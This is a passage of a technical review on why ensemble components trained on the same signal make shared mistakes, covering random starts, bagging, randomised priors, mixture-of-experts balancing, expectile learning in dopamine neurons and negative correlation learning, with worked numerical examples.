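### Identical starts and different starts

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and starting weights and receive the same batches in the same order. On the first batch they compute the same gradient, so the update w − η ∂L/∂w gives them the same new weights. The same happens on every later batch, so their weights stay identical throughout training.

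Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested this case in *Deep Ensembles*. On Google's TPU chips, two such runs always produced networks with identical predictions. On graphics processors (GPUs), the predictions differed slightly, probably because these chips do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

The shape of the loss can make a tiny difference grow. If two networks' weights differ by a small amount δ, one gradient step on the same batch changes the difference to about (1 − ηh)δ, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. For small steps, the difference shrinks where the loss curves upward, as in a bowl, and grows where it curves downward. The loss of a linear model with squared error and enough varied data is a single bowl, so every starting point leads to the same weights. A neural network's loss has many low regions,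 and different starting points usually lead to different ones.

Fort and colleagues measured how much the resulting networks differ. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran further experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ImageNet. They compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared predictions by the share of test images that two networks classified differently.

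Networks from different random starts had nearly orthogonal weights, with a cosine similarity close to 0. This is weak evidence about their behaviour, because the weights were almost orthogonal before training began. Two random vectors with a million entries each typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.001.

Comparing predictions is more informative. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed with each other on many more images than successive versions of one network from the same training run. For their accuracy, they also disagreed more than variants made by altering a trained network's weights. Changing only the batch order also produced some disagreement, but less than changing the starting weights.

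These findings are compatible with Hacohen and colleagues' results because the two groups used different yardsticks. Fort and colleagues compared separately started networks with close relatives of a single network, and found them diverse. Hacohen and colleagues compared them with independent classifiers, and found them alike. Fort and colleagues also calculated how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were uncorrelated. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the figure is

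2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 8/9 = 18.9%.

The first term covers images that only one network gets right, and the second covers images that both get wrong with different answers. In the experiments, even networks trained from different random starts disagreed less often than this limit allows.

Networks that share the beginning of their training are less useful together than networks trained from separate random starts. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained one network briefly, made five copies, and finished training each copy with a different batch order. They compared ensembles of these copies with ensembles of five networks from separate random starts.

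| Data set | Five separate starts | Five copies of a partly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.15% | 75.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.85% | 59.83% |

The difference was small on the easiest task but two to three percentage points on the harder ones. The copies all ended in one basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. But Lion and colleagues also showed that useful diversity exists within a single basin, though ordinary training does not easily find it. When they trained networks within one basin to imitate an existing ensemble trained from separate starts, the networks closed much of the gap.

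### Inputs for which the labels do not settle the answer

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that these models can behave very differently in use, although developers often treat them as interchangeable. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, adds that these differences can appear even when developers have dealt with known problems such as poor data, and that behaviour can vary between training runs.

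The same training can make components agree on some inputs and differ on others. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts a fracture score from two measurements of an X-ray, the outline x₁ and the density x₂, using w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training image the two measurements are equal, and the correct score is their common value. The loss is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The two weights always have the same gradient, so training changes their sum but never their difference.

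| Starting weights | Final weights | Score when both measurements are 1 | Score when only the outline is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

The labels determine the score for images in which the measurements agree, so both models give the same answer there. No training image shows what to do when the measurements differ, so each model's answer in those cases still depends on its random starting weights. Tests on images like those in the training set can't reveal this difference between the models.

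But even when the training signal leaves the answer open, a shared learning tendency can make the models agree. Suppose the same X-rays record the outline in units that make its values three times as large, which also triples the gradient of its weight. If both weights start near zero, the outline contributes about nine tenths of the score in every run, so the models give nearly the same answer even when the measurements conflict. Similarly, every network trained on the images of digits and vehicles relied on the digit, although the labels did not determine which half to use.

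Experiments on unfamiliar images show both effects. Hacohen and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on photographs of indoor scenes, computer-generated pictures and random pixels. The networks agreed less when the images were less like the training photographs, but they always agreed more than random labels would. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. On a scale where 0 means identical predicted probabilities, the difference was 0.384 between networks from different random starts and 0.153 between versions of one network from a single training run.

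This variation is a risk for anyone who deploys a single model, because they cannot tell from a test score which behaviour the model has. It can be useful in an ensemble, where disagreement between models may be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

### Whether internal representations converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a broader kind of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal features become more similar across architectures and even across types of data, such as images and text, because the models all approach a common statistical description of the world. If so, even components with different designs and training data would come to resemble each other as they improved. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) later used the hypothesis to predict that larger language models should match human brain activity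 more closely, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applied it to models that predict the effects of actions.

The strongest criticism comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which shows that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' features are unrelated. One such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among a set of inputs. For unrelated features, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of inputs, so wider models seem more alike. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

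To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. When a study reported the highest score over all layers, they also took the highest score over all layers in each shuffled version.

After this correction, the apparent convergence in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. To measure agreement on neighbours, researchers find each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear in both lists. With ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, unrelated models share only 1% of them by chance on average, regardless of width.

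Later papers question what this contrast means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which draws on dozens of pretrained models and thousands of training runs, argues that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. It is therefore still unclear whether representations converge globally.

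Features can also be similar for reasons other than a shared description of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Their average similarity (CKA) was 0.612 after training, but models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the common architecture, and in this comparison training made the models less alike. The trained models' features were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. That is a bad sign for redundancy, although models with similar features can still give different answers.

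For redundant components, agreement about neighbours matters more than agreement about distances. Suppose two networks find the same nearest neighbours for an X-ray, and each network gives the X-ray the most common label among those neighbours. They will give the same answer, right or wrong, even if they place the neighbours at different distances. Real networks share only some of their neighbours and do not classify in exactly this way. The surviving evidence for convergence therefore makes shared mistakes more plausible but does not show how common they are.

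## Giving components different data, starting points or learning rules

If components trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, one remedy is to train them differently. A developer can give each component its own data sample, source of randomness, architecture or learning rule. These methods encourage diversity only indirectly, because the loss does not reward a component for differing from the others.

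### Bagging and random forests

Leo Breiman introduced bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, in 1996. A program draws N examples at random from a training set of N, putting each one back before drawing the next. In this bootstrap sample, some examples appear several times and others not at all. The program trains one component on the sample, repeats the procedure for every other component, and combines their answers by averaging or voting.

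The chance that a single draw misses a given example is 1 − 1/N, so the chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − 1/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches 1/e, or about 0.368. A bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct examples. With 1,000 X-rays, each component trains on about 632 different images, and any two components share about 400.

Bagging works well for decision trees. At each node of a tree, the training program chooses the yes-or-no test that best separates the labels. If leaving out a few X-rays changes the first test, all the later tests can change too, so trees trained on slightly different data can make quite different mistakes.

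Bagged trees can still be too similar. Suppose ten measurements describe each X-ray, and the outline of the bone is by far the most informative. This will be true in nearly every bootstrap sample, so nearly every tree will test the outline first. Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, prevent this by considering only a random subset of the measurements at each node. If the subset contains three of the ten, 70% of trees cannot test the outline first. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) identifies resampling and these random subsets as the two sources of randomness in a forest, and attributes the benefit to lower correlation between the trees.

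The restriction makes each tree less accurate, but the formula for the variance of an average shows why the forest can still improve. Suppose bagged trees have an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of 0.5, and the restriction changes these to 1.2 and 0.2. The error variance of a very large ensemble then falls from 0.5 to 0.24.

### Why resampling stopped helping deep networks

Neural networks did not benefit in the same way. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compared ensembles of four or five image classifiers. The networks in an ensemble differed in their random starting weights, in their bootstrap samples of the training data, or in both. Those that differed only in starting weights all used the full training set. The table gives the percentage of test images that the ensembles classified correctly.

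| Data set and architecture | One network | Different starts | Different samples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet type | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Adding resampling to the ensembles with different starting points lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. In the last row, bagging alone did worse than a single network trained on all the data.

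Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the 37% of examples missing from each resampled training set. To check whether the repeated examples also did harm, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the full set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the loss of distinct examples was the main problem. Resampling also did not increase the share of images that at least one network in an ensemble classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 that share was 89.9% with either different starting points or different samples, and on CIFAR-100 it was 78.6% with different starting points and 75.5% with different samples.

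*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) gave the same reason for training every network on the whole data set. It found that random starting weights and a random order of examples were enough for good performance in practice.

Bagged ensembles of larger, newer networks have also been less accurate than ensembles trained on all the data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, the best single ResNet-110 network got 74.5% of images right, an ensemble trained on all the data got 79.3%, and a bagged ensemble got 77.1%. On photographs of retinas, the ensemble trained on all the data reached 91.1%, while the bagged ensemble reached 89.4%, slightly below the best single network's 89.5%.

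Missing examples are not the only reason bagging fails to help neural networks. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found that bootstrap ensembles gave no benefit over simpler baselines, even after adjusting for the share of distinct examples. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, because missing data can explain why bagged networks do worse even if correcting for it gives them no advantage. Random starting weights probably already supply most of the differences that resampling would. Decision trees have no random starting weights, so differences between them must come from elsewhere.

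Resampling can still help measure uncertainty. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, note that any fitted model is uncertain because its training data are a random sample, and that neural networks have a further source of uncertainty. An ensemble trained on one fixed data set does not show how a different sample would have changed its predictions. For networks that predict numbers, Sluijterman and colleagues use a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new labels instead of leaving examples out.

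Lee and colleagues also found that ensemble members did not need to be fully separate networks and could share their first few layers before branching. On ImageNet, an ensemble of four Network in Network classifiers reached 64.1% accuracy when they were separate and 65.7% when they shared a few early layers. Each branch was two to three percentage points more accurate than a separately trained network, perhaps because the shared layers learned from every branch's errors. With the AlexNet-type network, sharing only the first layer made little difference, but sharing all five convolutional layers lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 59.5% to 55.3%, below that of a single network.

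### Randomised prior functions

Networks trained on the same examples can agree even on inputs for which those examples give no guidance. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to make the networks' predictions differ on such inputs. Each component's prediction is the sum of the outputs of two networks. One network, called the prior function, has fixed random weights, and training adjusts the other until the sum fits the data.

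Suppose each component computes a weighted sum of the outline x₁ and density x₂ of a bone in an X-ray. Density is zero in every training image, and the correct score equals the outline. One component has the prior 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another has −0.2x₁ − 0.5x₂. If the trainable weights start at zero, training raises the outline weight to 0.7 in the first component and 1.2 in the second. Both components then score the training images correctly, but they give 0.8 and −0.5 on an image with an outline of 0 and a density of 1.

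Random starting weights could leave similar differences in this example. But developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would shrink the unused density weight to zero in every component. The penalty applies only to the trainable network, so it does not remove the fixed prior. The prior also lets the developer choose how much the components should differ without changing the starting weights, which affect how well training works.

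For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the method gives exactly the right amount of disagreement if each component also trains on slightly altered labels. Suppose each component estimates a number θ from n measurements y_i, and both the measurement noise and the prior have a variance of 1. The component draws a random prior value θ̃, adds new random noise z_i to each measurement, and minimises

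sum of (y_i + z_i − θ)² + (θ − θ̃)².

The minimum is at

θ = (sum of (y_i + z_i) + θ̃)/(n + 1).

The n noise terms and the prior value each have a variance of 1, so the variance among components is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1). This equals the posterior variance of θ after n measurements, which is 1 with no data, 0.1 after nine measurements and 0.01 after 99. Without the added noise, the variance among components after nine measurements would be 0.01, a tenth of the correct value.

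Osband and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. If the agent has not yet received any reward, all the components of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, so their predictions don't favor trying anything new. With random priors, some components predict a reward in situations the agent has never visited. For each episode, or attempt at the task, the agent picks one component at random and takes the actions for which that component predicts the most reward. This leads the agent to explore some of these situations, and the data it collects there gradually outweigh the prior.

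Disagreement created by priors contains no knowledge about the task. It can show that data are missing, but it cannot correct wrong labels in plentiful data.

### Predictions for several inputs together

Whether priors and resampling seem useful depends on how researchers test them. Suppose two ensembles both give an average fracture probability of 50% for each of two images from a hospital's new scanner. In the first ensemble, every network gives 50% for both images, so the ensemble gives a 25% probability that both bones are broken. In the second, half the networks give 100% for both images and half give 0%, so the probability that both are broken is 50%, and learning the truth about one image would also settle the other.

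*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) tested such joint predictions. Osband, who had proposed the priors, was a co-author. On artificial classification problems, none of the ensembles predicted single inputs measurably better than a single network did. But ensembles with random priors made much better joint predictions than ordinary ensembles when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem. Random priors also improved joint predictions on CIFAR-10, averaged over training sets of 10 to 50,000 images.

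Dwaracherla and colleagues objected that Nixon and colleagues had tested only small ensembles, on data with little noise, and had scored predictions one input at a time. But their own results on CIFAR-10 with its original labels were similar, because resampling did not improve results beyond what well-tuned priors achieved. Training each network on a random half of the examples made even the single-input predictions worse.

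Resampling did help when some labels were less reliable than others. In five of the ten classes, the researchers gave a quarter of the images random labels from the other five classes. Priors now made almost no difference. But training each network on a random 75% or 90% of the examples improved joint predictions, and using 90% also improved single-input predictions. An ensemble with these differences can be a better guide to what to investigate next, even if its average prediction is hardly more accurate.

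### Different architectures and training data

A developer who wants fewer shared mistakes can make larger changes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers to find which changes have the most effect. It paired a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in random starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. Most comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that any gain from combining two models could not be explained by one being much more accurate.

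For each pair of models, they counted the images that exactly one model classified correctly. On these images, the right model can outweigh the wrong one when the two are combined. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights had the fewest such images. Pairs with different settings had more, pairs with different architectures or objectives had more still, and pairs trained on different data had the most. Pairs with more of these images were also more accurate when combined.

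ResNet-50, which was 76.5% accurate alone, did best when paired with a version of ALIGN, which had learned to match images with captions and had not trained on ImageNet's labels. The ALIGN model was 75.5% accurate alone, but together the two reached 83.4%.

Combining models trained on different data helped partly because the models were confident about different things. When two models disagree, the more confident one usually determines the combined answer, and each model tended to be more confident than its partner on the images that only it got right. CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Two ResNet-50 networks trained from different starting points did not show this pattern.

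Even a much weaker model can be useful if its mistakes are different enough. EfficientNet-B3 alone was 80.9% accurate, and adding ALIGN raised this to 84.9%. BiT-1k improved only from 82.9% to 83.2% with the same partner. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reached up to 86.7% by combining a strong model with several weaker ones, each at most about 78% accurate alone.

The results are less encouraging for components trained on one shared signal. A new architecture changes how a network learns from the signal, but the largest gains came from models that had learned from something else. The models whose errors differed most from those of ResNet-50 usually had both a different objective and different data, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. It suggests that adding a second source of feedback can help more than designing a second architecture, although the second source can reduce the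 common error only where it does not contain the same faults as the first.

### Different rules for learning from one reward

Components can also learn lasting differences from a single signal if they respond to it differently. Suppose a component predicts a reward V and then receives a reward r, so its error is r − V. It raises its prediction by a times the error if the reward was higher than predicted, and lowers it by b times the size of the error if the reward was lower. With small steps, the prediction settles where the average upward and downward moves are equal.

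If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, this happens where

½a(10 − V) = ½bV,

so V = 10a/(a + b). Let τ = a/(a + b), and the component settles at 10τ. A component with a = 0.09 and b = 0.01, for instance, has a τ of 0.9 and settles at 9. From there, a reward of 10 moves the prediction up by 0.09 × 1, and a reward of 0 moves it down by 0.01 × 9, which is the same amount.

Statisticians call this value the τ-expectile of the reward. It minimises a squared error in which positive errors have weight τ and negative errors have weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally and the component learns the mean reward.

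| Component | Reward is always 5 | Reward is 0 or 10, equally often | Reward is 10 once in ten trials, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.12 |
| τ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| τ = 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

More data does not make these components agree unless the reward is constant. They all receive the same rewards, but each minimises a different loss, and different losses can have different best answers. Starting values do not affect where the components end up. In the second case, a component with a τ of 0.9 ends at 9 whether it starts at 0 or at 10.

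This kind of disagreement does not make the components useful as substitutes for one another. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the predictions 1, 5 and 9 have average squared errors of 41, 25 and 41, or about 35.7 overall. Their average prediction is 5, with an average squared error of 25. The difference, about 10.7, is the diversity by the standard definition, but the ensemble predicts no better than the component with τ = 0.5 does alone. The components are useful because their estimates, which range from pessimistic to optimistic, together describe how the reward varies. The mean is 5 both for a constant reward of 5 and for an even chance of 0 or 10, but the components disagree only in the second case.

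### Evidence from dopamine neurons

Some of the best evidence that such learners exist comes from the brain. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported that these neurons signal errors relative to different predictions, as the expectile model would suggest. On the classical view, they all signal the same error, relative to one common prediction.

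*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the findings. Each neuron has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a decrease to an increase, and this point varies between neurons. Neurons also differ in how strongly they respond to positive errors compared with negative ones. The correlation between these two differences is the most telling result, because an expectile learner that gives more weight to positive errors should also settle on a higher prediction. Random variation between neurons would explain the differences but not the correlation. The researchers could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' reversal points and asymmetries.

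Later work has questioned the cause of the asymmetry more than the asymmetry itself. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* notes that these findings do not explain where the asymmetry comes from. It proposes a model in which the asymmetry results from how neurons normalise rewards (scale them relative to a reference level), rather than from separate learning rates for outcomes that are better or worse than expected.

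*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* considers how the differences could arise in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine. One pathway there learns mainly from positive errors and another mainly from negative ones, so the first could develop a higher estimate of the same reward than the second. Each pathway might calculate errors from its own estimate, or both might use one error calculated from their combined estimate.

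Expectile learning needs each component to compare the reward with its own prediction. If the component with a = 0.09 and b = 0.01 learned from a common prediction of 5 instead, a reward of 10 would raise its estimate by 0.45 and a reward of 0 would lower it by 0.05. With the two rewards equally likely, the estimate would keep rising by an average of 0.2 per trial unless something such as gradual decay held it back.

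*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* also reports the basic pattern, in recordings of single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. The neurons had different value predictions, which were correlated with their asymmetries, and they learned at consistently different rates from good and bad outcomes. According to the paper, the model does not explain all the differences between neurons.

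*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fitted a similar model to recorded dopamine neurons, and each neuron settled on a different estimate of the reward. The study then simulated groups of neurons that send signals to different parts of the striatum. A group of biased learners gives an accurate average only if its biases balance. Two groups estimated rewards more accurately than a mixture of all the neurons did, while two others consistently underestimated rewards.

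### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, components differ because they train on different inputs. These layers are common in large language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the one or few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer's output is the average of their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. A model can therefore have a large total capacity but use only a small part of it on each token.

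The experts are therefore specialized, not redundant. If the one that handles most computer code gives bad outputs, no other expert corrects them.

Training can undo even this division of labour. If random starting weights make one expert slightly more useful than the others, the router sends it more tokens. The extra training improves that expert and raises its scores, so it receives still more tokens. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that rarely used experts get too little gradient to learn well, while busy experts slow the computation. In extreme cases, a few experts process most tokens and the rest are almost idle, which *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) calls routing collapse.

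The standard remedy is a balancing loss, which developers add to the main loss. For N experts it is

αN × sum of f_i P_i,

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is its average probability according to the router, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts in perfectly even use, the sum is 4 × (¼ × ¼) = ¼, so the loss is α. If one expert receives every token and has an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 2.8α. The fractions f_i are counts and have no gradient, so training acts through the probabilities. The gradient for P_i is αN f_i, which means that the penalty pushes hardest against the busiest expert.

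*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this loss both prevents collapse and spreads work evenly over the chips that run the experts, and that these two purposes can conflict. The chips run most efficiently when every expert does the same amount of work, but the text may not divide into equally common kinds. If α is too large, the penalty interferes with learning to predict text.

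*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) shows the conflict in a simple setting, with 16 linear experts fitted to data generated from a known mixture of linear models. Without a balancing penalty, training used an effective 6.09 experts when the true models were equally common and 3.82 when some were more common than others, almost exactly matching the data. The penalty could make training succeed less often, even when the true models were equally common. Using all 16 experts equally was the wrong target because there were fewer true models than experts.

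*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* describes a 2024 method that balances the load without an extra loss, whose gradient could conflict with the main task. The method adds an adjustable number to each expert's score before the router selects experts. The training program lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

### Why balanced use does not make experts distinct

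None of these balancing methods depends on what the experts compute. Suppose four experts are exact copies of one another and the router divides the tokens evenly among them. The balancing loss is α, its value for even use, but the layer has no more useful variety than one expert. Now suppose three experts handle ordinary prose, code and legal text, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the tokens, and the router always chooses the right one with full confidence. The loss is 3α × (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 1.38α, so the three specialists are penalised more than the four copies.

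Some researchers therefore add terms that encourage specialisation. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) combines a balancing term with one that encourages decisive routing. The balancing term uses only average probabilities, so it has the same value whether the router gives two experts 50% each on every input or sends half the inputs entirely to each expert. The second term favours sending each input to one expert, but the two experts could still be identical.

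*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) adds losses meant to shape what the experts learn. One encourages experts in the same layer to differ, and another links routing across layers. The paper proves that strongly specialised experts can, in principle, have perfectly balanced loads, so specialisation and load balancing do not have to conflict. The proof constructs a suitable division of the tokens, but it does not show that ordinary training will find one or that real text will divide so evenly.

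Measuring specialisation is also difficult. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) uses the share of a subject's tokens that the router sends to each expert. With eight experts, a share of about 12.5% for every expert means that the subject doesn't affect routing, while a share of 50% for one expert suggests that it specialises in the subject. The experts could still be alike, because this measures only the router's choices.

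*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) measures pairwise expert similarity by running all the experts on the same tokens and averaging the cosine similarity between their outputs. An earlier method removed the most-used experts and measured how much the model's performance fell, but testing every combination of removed experts takes far more computation.

The measure would expose four identical copies, but a low similarity score does not prove that the experts have specialised usefully. In normal use, an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, and its outputs on other tokens may be arbitrary because it had little training on them. Two experts can therefore score as very different because of outputs that the model never uses. Even a real difference does not provide a backup, because the less an expert's outputs resemble those of a failed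 expert, the less able it is to take over that expert's tokens.

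## Negative correlation learning and joint training

A developer can encourage diversity through the loss, rather than through different data, priors or architectures, by making each component's training depend on the others' answers. At the extreme, the whole ensemble is trained as a single model. Large networks usually do worse when trained this way than when trained separately, even though joint training optimizes the combined answer, which is the only one people use.

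### Liu and Yao's penalty

In 1996 Rosen trained networks one after another and penalised each new network if its errors correlated with those of the earlier ones. Yong Liu and Xin Yao then trained all the networks at the same time and called the method negative correlation learning. In *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), component i has the loss

e_i = ½(f_i − y)² + λp_i,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty

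p_i = (f_i − f̄) × sum over j ≠ i of (f_j − f̄).

As before, f_i is the component's prediction and f̄ is the mean of the predictions. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other components' deviations add up to −(f_i − f̄), and the penalty is −(f_i − f̄)². It is never positive, and it lowers a component's loss more the further its prediction is from the mean. For predictions of 8, 11 and 14, the penalties are −9, 0 and −9.

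### The update for each component

To adjust the weights, the training program needs to know how fast e_i changes as f_i changes. Liu and Yao held the mean constant in this calculation, as if changing f_i had no effect on f̄. The sum in the penalty is then constant too, and the derivative is

(f_i − y) + λ × sum over j ≠ i of (f_j − f̄) = (f_i − y) − λ(f_i − f̄).

A positive value makes the program lower the prediction, and a negative value makes it raise the prediction. With a target of 10, the three components receive these signals:

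| | Predicts 8 | Predicts 11 | Predicts 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| λ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0, each component's signal is its own error. With λ = 1, every signal is 1, the error of the mean, so the program lowers the first component's prediction even though it is already too low. If all three predictions fall by 1, they become 7, 10 and 13, and their mean is exactly right.

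The signal can also be written as

(f̄ − y) + (1 − λ)(f_i − f̄).

The first term is the same for every component and corrects the ensemble's error. The second pulls each component towards the mean with strength 1 − λ. For any λ below 1, the method weakens the pull towards agreement that independent training would exert, rather than pushing the components apart. At λ = 1 the pull is gone, and above 1 the second term pushes components away from the mean.

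### The connection to ambiguity

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, point out that the mean is not constant, because it rises by 1/M whenever one of the M predictions rises by 1. Treating it as constant also makes the derivation contradict itself, since the last step requires deviations from the mean to add up to zero, which deviations from a constant generally do not.

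Yet the update is exactly right for a different loss. Suppose we subtract a fraction κ of the ambiguity from the average individual error:

E = average of ½(f_j − y)² − κ × average of ½(f_j − f̄)².

If f̄ is free to move, the derivative of E with respect to f_i is

(1/M)[(f_i − y) − κ(f_i − f̄)].

This is Liu and Yao's signal with κ = λ, apart from the factor 1/M, which a larger learning rate can offset. By the ambiguity decomposition, E at κ = 1 is half the ensemble's squared error. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore changes independent training into joint training, in which the components minimise the loss of their combined answer.

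*Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) derived the same loss for squared error, but from bounds on a model's error on new data.

### Symbols and limits for the penalty strength

Papers on the subject use several scales for the strength of the penalty. Brown and colleagues use γ when they differentiate Liu and Yao's loss correctly, with a moving mean. The signal is then (f_i − y) − 2γ(1 − 1/M)(f_i − f̄), so

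λ = 2γ(1 − 1/M).

The factor 2 comes from differentiating a square, and the factor 1 − 1/M comes from the mean changing with each component's output. For three components, λ = 1 corresponds to γ = 0.75. *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017) halves the penalty as well as the squared error. With the mean held constant, halving the penalty cancels the 2 and gives the same signal as Liu and Yao's.

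| Symbol | Independent training | Joint training | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, in Liu and Yao's work | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| λ, in the analysis by Brown and colleagues | 0 | 1 | Below M/(M − 1) |
| γ, in the same analysis | 0 | M/(2(M − 1)) | Below M²/(2(M − 1)²) |
| β, as Jeffares and colleagues define it | 0 | 1 | At most 1 |

The limits M/(M − 1), which is 1.5 for three components, and 1 apply to different movements. Brown and colleagues considered one component moving while the others stay fixed. Its signal then changes at the rate 1 − λ(1 − 1/M), which is positive only if λ is below M/(M − 1). If the rate is negative, the loss curves downward and has no minimum where the prediction can settle. But two components can also move in opposite directions and leave the mean unchanged. The rate is then 1 − λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.

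Brown and colleagues found that λ = 1 was a useful upper limit in practice, because the networks' weights tended to grow excessively above it, but they left open whether the limit could be proved. Jeffares and colleagues later proved it for almost any loss that can grow without limit. Above β = 1, the components can keep lowering the training loss indefinitely by moving their predictions further apart.

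### How negative the correlation can be

Despite its name, negative correlation learning cannot make every pair of components err in opposite directions when there are more than two. If one component's prediction is too high and another's is too low, a third that is also wrong must err in the same direction as one of them.

The exact limit follows from the variance of the average error, σ²(1/M + ρ(M − 1)/M). A variance cannot be negative, so 1 + ρ(M − 1) must be at least zero, and

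ρ ≥ −1/(M − 1).

The lower limit on the correlation between equally noisy components is −1 for two components, −0.5 for three, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred. If the correlation differs between pairs, the limit applies to the average over all pairs.

In a large ensemble, even a slightly negative correlation between components is valuable. With ten components, lowering ρ from 0 to −0.1 reduces the variance of their average from 0.1σ² to 0.01σ². But components that learn from one signal usually start with a positive correlation, and most of the possible reduction in variance comes from removing it. With the same ten components, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0 reduces the variance from 0.55σ² to 0.1σ².

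### Where negative correlation learning has worked

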